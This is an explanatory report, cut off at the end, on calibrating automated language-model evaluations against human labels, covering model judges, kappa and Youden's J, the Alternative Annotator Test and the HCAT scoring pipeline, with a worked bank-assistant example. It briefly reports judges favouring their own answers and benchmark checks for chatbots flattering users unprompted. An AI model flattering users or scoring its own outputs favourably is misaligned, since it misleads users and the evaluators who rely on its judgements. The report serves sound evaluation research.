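# Human-in-the-loop calibration of automated testing for language models, and where human verification is still needed

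## What automated testing of a language model involves, and where people come in

In automated testing of a language model, software sends the model questions and scores its answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and document assistants, write free text, and their owners change them too often for anyone to reread every answer each time. In human-in-the-loop calibration, people also judge some of the answers, and the testers use those judgments to learn how far off the software's scores are and to correct them.

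*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that joins nine countries and the European Union. It defines automated evaluation as testing in which no person directly judges whether each answer is correct. People still have a good deal to do in other parts of the test.

The running example in this report is an invented bank that has built an assistant to answer staff questions from the bank's policies, contracts and fee schedules. The assistant is a retrieval-augmented system, which means it fetches passages from a fixed document collection and a language model then writes an answer from them. Another program has generated about 10,000 test questions from the same documents. One person marking the answers at two minutes each would need about eight working weeks to finish a single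 run.

### The parts of a test

Each test has a question, an expected behaviour and a scorer. The question might be what the bank charges for closing a two-year savings account early. The expected behaviour might be a fixed answer ("£25") or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. If the documents do not contain the answer, the assistant is expected to decline to give one. The scorer compares the assistant's response with the expected behaviour and returns a verdict or a number.

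In its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic gives a rule for the first two parts: two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass or fail verdict. If they would not, the ambiguity adds noise to the score.

A reader cannot tell from the final score alone whether a fault lies in the model or in some part of the test. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published computations. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score was 95%. Because the program also changed, the whole increase cannot be attributed to the scorer, but the model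 itself was the same.

### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is an exact match, which checks whether the answer contains a given string or number. An executable check might run a program the model has written against a set of tests, or look in a database to see whether a booking exists. Both methods need few resources and are repeatable, but they require a target that can be stated precisely in advance. Similarity metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers developed for translation and summaries, relax this requirement slightly by measuring how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They cope with some rewording but capture meaning poorly. For example, "The bank waives the fee" and "the bank never waives the fee" share nearly all their words despite having opposite meanings.

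A judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. It receives the answer and some context, such as the question, a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges as a way out of a trade-off between human raters, who understood meaning but were slow and costly, and automatic metrics, which were fast but needed tasks with a formal target. The trade-off was worst for open-ended answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions covering tasks such as writing, role-play and reasoning. Most of the questions had no reference answer for word-overlap metrics to use, and rules for scoring the answers were nearly impossible to write. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as the judge, matched human preferences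 on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people matched each other.

Lower cost also encouraged the use of automated judges. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that a judge with a single rubric equalled or beat nonexpert graders in several cases at under a thousandth of the cost. The comparison used only three human graders on each of two tests.

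Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, distinguish pointwise scoring, where the judge sees one answer at a time, pairwise scoring, where it picks the better of two, and listwise scoring, where it ranks a whole set. These formats can give inconsistent results. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not pick the first when it sees them side by side. The bank uses pointwise scoring with two verdicts, pass and fail.

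A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given. Zheng and colleagues tested a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it the candidate answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it was also given a reference solution. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the same limitation applies to other tasks. For example, a judge that sees only the bank assistant's answer and the passage it was based on cannot tell that the passage comes from last year's fee schedule. A survey by You and colleagues covers newer judges that run tools and look up evidence before deciding, and reports uneven gains so far.

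Anthropic recommends code-based checks wherever they will do, judges where they will not, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

### Where a person can enter

People can write or vet the questions, the expected answers and the rubric before the run. At the bank, someone who knows the fee schedule should do this, because a question based on a misread contract will produce wrong verdicts however good the judge is.

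Once the model has produced its answers, people can label a sample of them. A human label is one person's verdict on one answer. The answers with both a human label and a machine score form the calibration set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to validate automated scores this way, using a representative sample. Human labels count as correct in the arithmetic below, although Dev and colleagues warn that human graders also make mistakes.

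People can also judge the doubtful cases. A tester can let the judge return "unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, an option Anthropic recommends, and send those cases to a person. Unlike labelling a sample, this is a way to correct individual verdicts, and it gives a poor picture of how the judge does on the rest because the cases are unusually hard.

Finally, someone can audit the result by reading the questions, the answers and the judge's reasons together. This can uncover faults that comparing labels would miss. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that some tasks in one of its own benchmarks instructed the model to reach a stated score but were scored as if it had to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction failed. An auditor can also check whether the test measures the right thing, because testers who want to automate are drawn to whatever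 a machine can easily score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency's January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective.

### Measuring a judge against people

Suppose people at the bank label 400 of the assistant's answers, 300 as good and 100 as bad. The judge scores the same 400 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
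|---|---|---|---|
| People say good | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| People say bad | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 315 | 85 | 400 |

The agreement rate is the share of answers on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Here it is 285 plus 70 out of 400, or 89%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a judge that passed every answer without reading it would score 75%.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

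kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People pass 75% of the answers and the judge passes 78.75%. Two raters passing answers at random at those rates would both pass about 59% and both fail about 5%, so they would agree on about 64%. The observed agreement is 88.75%, so kappa is (0.8875 − 0.6438) / (1 − 0.6438), or 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

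Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 285 of 300, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, which gives 0.65. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, meaning that its verdicts give no information about whether an answer is good or bad.

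Researchers disagree about which of these to report. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three sets of human-labelled answers and used kappa as their main measure. On MT-Bench, an agreement rate of 85% corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Their agreement rate excludes comparisons that people called a tie, so chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They also found that a judge's rank depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of the 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness rather than preference.

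Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that both agreement and kappa change with the mix of good and bad answers. The bank's figures support this objection. If 380 of the 400 answers had been good and the judge had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, agreement would have risen to 94% and kappa would have dropped to 0.50, while J would have stayed at 0.65.

Collot and colleagues give an example in which the choice of measure leads to choosing the wrong judge. Out of 1,000 answers, 83 broke a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless answers, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher agreement, 90% to 85%, only because most of the answers were harmless. The first has the higher J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), 0.61 to 0.49, and catches more violations. They recommend using J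 or balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks judges in the same order as J.

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. One option is to use the level of agreement between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured this at a kappa of 0.80, using 1,994 items with three human labels each, and counted 27 of 54 models as reaching a human level of agreement. The bank's judge, at 0.68, would fall short, though kappa depends on the mix of answers, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

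### One answer, an average, a ranking

How good the judge must be depends on what the bank wants from it.

If the aim is to judge a single answer, for instance to decide whether a staff member may rely on it, every error matters. Of the 315 answers that the judge passed, 30 were bad, nearly one in ten. At the same rates, the judge would pass about 750 bad answers among the full 10,000. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of judges on mathematical reasoning, often found accuracy above 80% but still advised against relying fully on individual verdicts in fields such as law and health care.

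An average score is less affected by the judge's mistakes than individual verdicts are, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The judge wrongly passed 30 answers and wrongly failed 15, so it reports a pass rate of 78.75% where people found 75%. It was wrong about 11% of the answers but missed the average by less than 4 points. Adding more questions will not close that gap, because it only makes the judge's figure vary less around the wrong value. Only human labels can be used to measure the error and correct it.

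Ranking models requires even less, since only their order has to be right. Collot and colleagues show that a judge shrinks the difference between two models to J times its true size. Two versions of the bank's assistant that truly differ by 5 points would appear 3.25 points apart, but still in the right order.

This holds only while the judge makes the same kinds of error on both versions. Suppose the new version writes more fluently, and the judge passes half of its bad answers, compared with 30% of the old version's. If the new version's true pass rate is 72%, the judge will report about 82% and rank it above the old version, which is better. *JuStRank* (2025) makes this objection to testing judges only on single answers, because such a test overlooks a judge's bias towards particular systems.

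The evidence on rankings is also mixed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Every judge agreed poorly with the voters on single comparisons, with a median kappa of 0.22. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since only one user voted on each comparison. The judges differed far more in how closely their rankings of the nine systems matched the voters' ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close, each with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 is the same order, 0 no relation), or 2 of the 36 possible pairs reversed. GPT-6 Luna had a correlation of 0.17, or 15 pairs reversed. A judge with a kappa of about 0.3 could therefore produce a nearly correct ranking, but was not guaranteed to.

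Agreement between automated judges does not show that people would agree with them. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test built on the legal work of magistrates, four automated judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The choice among those four therefore hardly mattered, but the result does not show whether magistrates would have ranked the models the same way. A high rank correlation with people can also make a judge look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high correlation is easier to achieve with many systems of very unequal quality, whereas practitioners usually compare a few good ones. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that automatic rankings became much less reliable when the models were close in quality. The same concern applies to the bank, which is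 choosing between two versions of one assistant.

### Three views of the division of labour

One view, recommended in Anthropic's developer documentation, is that model judges should do most of the scoring, because many slightly noisy scores are worth more than a few careful ones. The HCAT framework (human-calibrated automated testing) develops in detail the view that machine scores become trustworthy only once testers have calibrated them against a sample of human judgments. A third view is that experts should keep the most important checks, because a model judge can miss what a specialist would see, and correcting the average score does not help with a single dangerous answer.

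The disagreement is about how many human labels a judge can save and when the correction fails. It is also about which answers people should review, whether human labels are consistent enough to serve as the target, and whether a person needs to read machine-written questions before they are used.

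## The case for letting model judges do most of the scoring

People who want model judges to do most of the scoring argue that a good judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, costs far less, and applies one standard to every answer. If they are right about agreement, paying a second person to mark answers adds little, because that person would disagree with the first about as often as the judge does.

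Model judges cost far less than human reviewers. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges and found that the configuration with the highest agreement cost about $0.001 per evaluation. At that price, the bank could score all 10,000 answers for about $10 and repeat this after every change to the assistant. It could also see more clearly which types of document the assistant handles badly. If there are 50 types, 400 human labels cover only eight answers per type on average, while the judge's scores cover 200.

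One argument for model judges is that they can hold every answer to a single standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that people get tired and misread guidelines, whereas a judge receives the same instructions for every answer. However, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that many widely used judges do not apply the scoring scheme they are given, so their overall verdicts can be inconsistent with their own scores on individual criteria.

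### MT-Bench and the judges that followed

Much of the early confidence in model judges came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups by Zheng and colleagues. One question asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asked the model to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes.

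On the first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, which made up about a third of the votes. The researchers counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. GPT-4 still did as well as a person, but people often disagreed on this task.

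Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for closely matched ones, such as the bank's two versions, to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4 as judges, and researchers now use MT-Bench mainly to test them. The gap that Norman and colleagues found between raw agreement and kappa persisted in judges as recent as April 2026.

### Narrow tasks with explicit criteria

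Judging which of two answers is better depends a lot on taste. Supporters of model judges can point to stronger results from 2026 on tasks that ask narrower questions.

One such task is similar to the bank's. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied an assistant at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, that uses approved material to answer patients' questions before and after surgery. They collected 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. For each exchange, two physicians separately judged whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly, which gave four possible classes. They settled any disagreement by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

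The judge made the same two decisions in the same order, with access to approved clinical guidance. The researchers had refined its instructions on 132 questions invented by physicians and made no further changes for the real patients.

The judge and the physicians chose the same class in 1,196 exchanges (93.1%), with a kappa of 0.852. On the simpler question of whether the response was correct, the judge passed 878 of 928 correct responses and failed 322 of 357 incorrect ones. Its sensitivity was 0.95 and its specificity 0.90, which gives a Youden's J of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the bank's judge. The 50 wrong fails and 35 wrong passes largely cancelled out, so the assistant's score was similar whether graded by the judge (71.1%) or the physicians (72.2%).

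Some of the wrong fails were also defensible. In half of them, the assistant said something relevant but didn't quite answer the patient's question, for example about timing or technique, and the judge was stricter about this than the physicians were.

The study's judge and assistant were the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have missed the same mistakes. All the patients came from one hospital group, which also limits the findings. Collaco and colleagues recommend the judge as a screening aid, not as a replacement for physicians. They cite a 2026 comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best judge matched clinicians on only four of eleven criteria.

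*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much scoring a judge makes possible. It tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, using 969 opening messages, a third of them taken directly from real conversations and the rest rewritten from real ones. These messages produced 3,147 checks, each a yes-or-no question about one reply, such as whether the chatbot flattered the user unprompted, or whether it failed to tell someone who was treating it as a person that it was an AI.

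Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 91,263 verdicts on replies from 26 models and three variants of one of them. A person spending two minutes on each verdict would have needed more than 3,000 hours. The researchers compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with labels from members of their own group. When they repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96.

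The two best scores went to models from xAI and OpenAI, so the judge did not rank its own maker's models first. But Claude Opus 4.6 had also helped to select the messages, rewrite some of them and decide which checks applied to each. Its standard for a violation therefore shaped the test, and rescoring with a different judge cannot show whether that standard was sound.

### Known biases and how to audit for them

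Both of these judges looked at one reply at a time, which avoids the best-known bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by having one model answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and then having judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and Claude v1 for only 24%. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

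Judges can also reward length. The same researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude v1 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference and there was too little data to confirm the bias.

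Newer judges have different biases from earlier ones. Answer order had little effect on the five later judges that Soumik tested. Style had the largest effect, and most judges preferred text with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A correction designed for one judge could therefore make another worse. At the bank, a new version of the assistant might score higher just because it uses more bullet points.

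Instructions and procedures that counter these biases help some judges. One strategy raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not statistically significant. The best combination of judge and strategy reached only 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.55.

No remedy works for every judge, so testers have to audit the judge they use. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends testing stability first, by running the judge several times on the same answers and measuring how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed SAGE, a related set of checks that needs no human labels. It measures whether a judge's preference between two answers is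 stable and whether its preferences are consistent across a whole set. For instance, a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Because these checks don't measure accuracy, a judge can pass them all and still be consistently wrong.

Google's next step is therefore to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa. The last step is to use several judges. Testers can give each judge a single criterion, so that polished writing does not raise the score for factual accuracy. They can also have at least two different models score the same answers and investigate if the gap between their scores grows.

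Extra judges add little if they all make the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Correcting for each judge's bias may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than adding judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, did this using five human-labelled datasets. The largest error fell to 1.2%, half that of the project's best panel of 14 models voting together.

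### The Alternative Annotator Test

Testers who audit a judge against human experts still have to decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon and colleagues propose comparing the judge with the human annotators who label the answers. If the judge matches the rest of the group about as well as a typical annotator does, testers can justify using it in place of another person. This procedure, the Alternative Annotator Test, needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 answers.

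Suppose Amir, Beth and Carl at the bank each label the same 100 answers as pass or fail, which takes them about ten hours in total. The judge scores the same answers.

1. Leave out one annotator, say Amir. For each answer, count how many of the other two agree with Amir and how many agree with the judge.
2. Work out the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as Amir, and the share on which Amir did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
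3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Amir's share, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Amir's reduced share. If it is, the judge wins against Amir.
5. Do the same for Beth and Carl, with a stricter threshold for significance, because three tests give the judge three chances to win by luck.
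6. Divide the number of wins by the number of annotators. The judge passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

In this example, all three people agreed on 75 answers. The judge disagreed with them on 10 of those, which count against it in every comparison. On another 21 answers, one person disagreed with both colleagues, and the judge agreed with the colleagues. That person was Amir 3 times, Beth 6 times and Carl 12 times. On the other 4 answers, one person also disagreed with both colleagues, but the judge agreed with that person, which produces ties.

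The significance test is a paired t-test. Each answer gets a value d, which is 1 if the annotator did better, −1 if the judge did better and 0 for a tie. The statistic is

t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of answers. For Amir, the mean is (10 − 3) / 100 = 0.07 and s is 0.356. With ε at 0.2, t is (0.07 − 0.2) / 0.0356, or −3.7. The more negative t is, the stronger the evidence for the judge.

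| Annotator left out | Judge's share | Annotator's share | t with ε = 0.2 | t with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.90 | 0.97 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Beth | 0.90 | 0.94 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Carl | 0.90 | 0.88 | −4.7 | −2.5 |

If the bank treats its staff as experts and sets ε at 0.2, all three results are significant and the judge passes with a winning rate of 1. If it sets ε at 0.1, the judge wins only against Carl and fails with a winning rate of 0.33. The labels are the same in both cases, so the bank should choose ε before it sees them.

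The recommended values also let a judge fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker. That makes sense if labelling cost is the only concern, but less so if the bank hired experts because mistakes are expensive.

### How often judges pass, and what a pass permits

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the original claim that model judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. With basic prompting, none of the six models won against any of its annotators. The sample was small, with three experts and about two labels per item, and the experts often disagreed, which makes the test harder to pass. Still, similar rates of agreement were not enough to justify replacing a person.

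The test requires the same people to label all the answers, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each answer, replaces one with the judge's verdict, and measures whether disagreement within the group rises. By default, a judge passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. The test often needed only about 100 answers.

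One study tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompting, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35.3%. With the best prompting for each judge, they passed in 47.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

The task mattered more than the choice of model. Every judge passed the test on a dataset of opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a dataset about loneliness. Agreement among people on the loneliness dataset was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.61 at best when a judge replaced one person. Judges are therefore as good as people only for some tasks, and testers need to check whether theirs are among them.

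If the judge passes, the bank can use it instead of recruiting another annotator of the same kind for the same task. Some evidence suggests that passing also reflects accuracy. On one of the image datasets, which had known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompting were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass does not make individual verdicts safe to rely on. The bank's judge passed with ε at 0.2 even though it contradicted a unanimous panel on 10 of 100 answers. At that rate, it would do so on about 1,000 answers in the full run. A pass also does not limit the error in the average score, because those 10 mistakes could all be in the same direction.

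The result also depends on the people in the comparison. If Amir, Beth and Carl all misread a contract in the same way as the judge, the test counts this as agreement. If the three people hardly agree with each other, a pass means little. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using their test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

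A judge can also match a group of annotators overall but not a subgroup within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test against all the annotators together. In separate tests for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group, and the other three failed for Latinx annotators. The bank could have a similar problem if its lawyers and branch staff apply different standards. To find out, it would need at least three labels per answer from each group.

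## The case for calibrating automated tests to human judgement

Suppose a program gives one of the bank assistant's answers 0.7 for how well the documents support it. Supporters of calibration argue that this score is hard to use until someone has found out how often people approve of answers that score 0.7. Once the bank knows this, it can accept the clear cases automatically and send the rest to a person.

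In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a complete testing procedure, HCAT, on this idea. They designed it for retrieval-augmented systems in banks, where a fixed document collection limits what a correct answer can contain. A program can therefore write questions from the documents and check the answers against them, while people label only a sample.

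### Objections to model judges

HCAT scores answers without a model judge. Sudjianto and colleagues argue that using one language model to assess another is circular, because the two may share misconceptions. If a bank's assistant and its judge both misread "business day" in a contract, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. They also argue that a bank would struggle to explain a judge's verdicts to a regulator.

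*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) explains that validation under the 2011 model risk guidance, which US banks followed at the time, covered conceptual soundness and outcome analysis, or roughly whether a method made sense for its purpose and whether its results held up. A bank would find it hard to defend an automated judge as conceptually sound if nobody could inspect its reasoning.

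The regulatory argument has since become weaker. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI from the scope of the new guidance. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, which suggests more human oversight and independent validation where a failure would do more harm. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider, but notes that the framework has no enforceable requirements. An examiner might still ask a US bank to explain its judge.

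HCAT is open to some of the same objections. Its scores come from smaller neural networks that are also hard to inspect, although a tester can see which two sentences produced a score. If the assistant uses the same kind of network to search for passages, those passages will score as relevant for the same reason the assistant chose them. A language model also writes the test questions.

### Generating the questions

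HCAT produces its questions in five steps.

1. **Embed the documents.** An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. **Reduce the dimensions.** Clustering works less well on very long vectors, so a program shortens them. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the passages vary most, while a method called UMAP tries to preserve both close neighbours and the overall layout.
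3. **Cluster the passages into topics.** K-means sorts them into a number of groups that the tester chooses in advance. DBSCAN looks for dense regions and treats stray passages as noise.
4. **Sample each topic.** The program draws passages from every topic, either in proportion to its size or with extra weight for important topics.
5. **Write the questions.** A language model picks out facts from each passage and writes questions about them. Some ask for a single fact, while others require inference or information from several passages. The program then keeps the questions that score well for relevance.

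Suppose the bank has 20,000 passages, 40 of them about closing a dead customer's account. Proportional sampling would give that topic 20 of the 10,000 questions. The bank could raise this to 200 because mistakes on that topic are serious, but it would then have to give those questions less weight when calculating the overall pass rate.

Sudjianto and colleagues warn that poor clustering leaves gaps in the test. Passages that fit no topic are one likely gap, since they produce no questions unless the bank samples them separately. The topics also reflect what the documents contain, which may differ from what staff ask about.

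HCAT adds deliberately difficult questions, such as ones that contain spelling mistakes or misleading information, or that ask about subjects the documents do not cover. After scoring, testers break the results down by topic and by type of question, then by both together. They might find that the assistant handles simple questions about mortgages well but fails on those that require two documents.

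### Scoring the answers

To score an answer, HCAT splits the question, the retrieved passages and the answer into sentences and embeds each one. It compares two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For any sentence s and text T, let best(s, T) be the highest similarity between s and a sentence in T. With a question Q of m sentences, retrieved passages C of n sentences and an answer A of k sentences, the four main scores are:

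| Score | Formula | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | (1/m) Σ best(qᵢ, C) | The assistant fetched the wrong passages |
| Groundedness | (1/k) Σ best(aᵢ, C) | The passages do not support the answer |
| Completeness | (1/n) Σ best(cᵢ, A) | The answer leaves out material from the passages |
| Answer relevance | (1/k) Σ best(aᵢ, Q) | The answer does not address the question |

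Suppose the assistant gives a two-sentence answer about closing a savings account early. The sentence stating the fee has a best match of 0.92 in the passages, but the sentence describing an exemption has only 0.48. Groundedness is the average, 0.70, which hides the weak sentence. HCAT also flags the sentence with the lowest match as a possible hallucination, meaning a statement the model made up.

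A correct answer can still score low on completeness. If the assistant retrieves a schedule of 30 fees and correctly answers a question about one of them, most of the schedule has no close match in the answer. Testers can give the irrelevant sentences less weight, but then they need a way to decide which sentences matter for each question.

Sudjianto and colleagues also propose measuring completeness with the Wasserstein distance. This treats the passages and the answer as two distributions of sentences and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

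W(C, A) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ d(cᵢ, aⱼ)

Here d is the distance between two sentences, γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from one to the other, and the minimum is over all ways of moving the whole distribution. A complete answer should have a small distance. For simplicity, they replace the minimum with the average distance over all pairs of sentences:

(1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(cᵢ, aⱼ)

This average is a poor substitute for the true Wasserstein distance. Suppose a passage has two sentences that are 0.6 apart, and the answer repeats both exactly. The true distance is 0, but the average is (0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 4, or 0.3. If the answer repeats only one of the sentences, the average is (0 + 0.6) / 2, which is also 0.3. The score therefore cannot distinguish a complete answer from one that omits half the passage. Calculating the true distance would solve this, and it takes little computing for a few sentences.

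Groundedness has a second version based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A model trained for this task reads the passages together with one sentence of the answer and produces a vector x. A linear classifier with weights w and constant b then gives a score z for entailment, meaning that the sentence follows from the passages:

z = w · x + b

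D = z / ‖w‖

entailment score = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

D is the distance from the classifier's decision boundary. A positive D means that the passages support the sentence, and a negative one suggests a hallucination. A sentence at D = 2 scores 0.88, and one at D = −1 scores 0.27. These scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are not yet the probability that a person would approve of the answer.

HCAT tests safety with classifiers that detect offensive language and programs that search answers for names and account numbers. It also tests for bias by changing a demographic word in a question, such as "man" to "woman", and checking whether the answer changes.

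### Turning a score into a probability

HCAT calibrates its scores in two stages, each with its own set of human labels. The bank could randomly split its 400 labelled answers into two sets of 200.

The bank uses the first 200 to learn how the machine score relates to human approval. With pass or fail labels, it can fit a logistic curve, a method also known as Platt scaling:

P(approval) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × score)))

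Suppose the best fit is a = −6 and b = 10. An answer that scores 0.5 then has a 27% chance of approval, one that scores 0.7 has 73%, and one that scores 0.9 has 95%.

If people use several grades, such as poor, acceptable and good, ordinal regression gives a probability for each. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of approval. It fits a series of steps, but with few labels these can reflect random variation in the sample.

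*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to calibrate three model judges that had scored hospital diagnoses more strictly than panels of experts. The researchers used 330 expert scores to fit a separate curve for each judge and criterion. Calibration raised the scores and brought the judges into closer agreement, as one would expect when every curve has the same human target. The corrected scores were closer to the experts' scale, but they fell within a narrower range because they could not go above 5, which made good diagnoses harder to tell apart.

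Testers also need to calibrate for the quantity they plan to report. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that calibrating for the average rating recovered that average almost exactly. But applying a pass mark to the calibrated ratings did not recover the share of items that people found acceptable.

Suppose people give 60% of a group of similar answers a 5 and the rest a 2. The average is 3.8, so a calibrated score might be 3.8 for every answer in the group. If the pass mark is 4, every answer will fail, although people accepted 60% of them. Calibrating directly for the probability of acceptance, as HCAT does with pass or fail labels, avoids this mistake.

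### Turning a probability into a verdict

The bank now knows that an answer has, say, a 73% chance of approval, but it still has to decide whether that is high enough. HCAT's second stage uses split conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen long-run rate, such as 90%.

1. For each of the other 200 labelled answers, take the probability that the curve gave to the human's actual label and subtract it from 1. If the curve gave a 90% chance of approval, the result is 0.1 if the person approved and 0.9 if they did not. A larger number means a more surprising label.
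2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of answers, α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 201 × 0.9 is 180.9, so the cut-off is the 181st number. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. For each new answer, keep every label that would be no more surprising than the cut-off. "Pass" stays if the probability of approval is at least 0.38, and "fail" stays if it is at most 0.62.

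| Probability of approval | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
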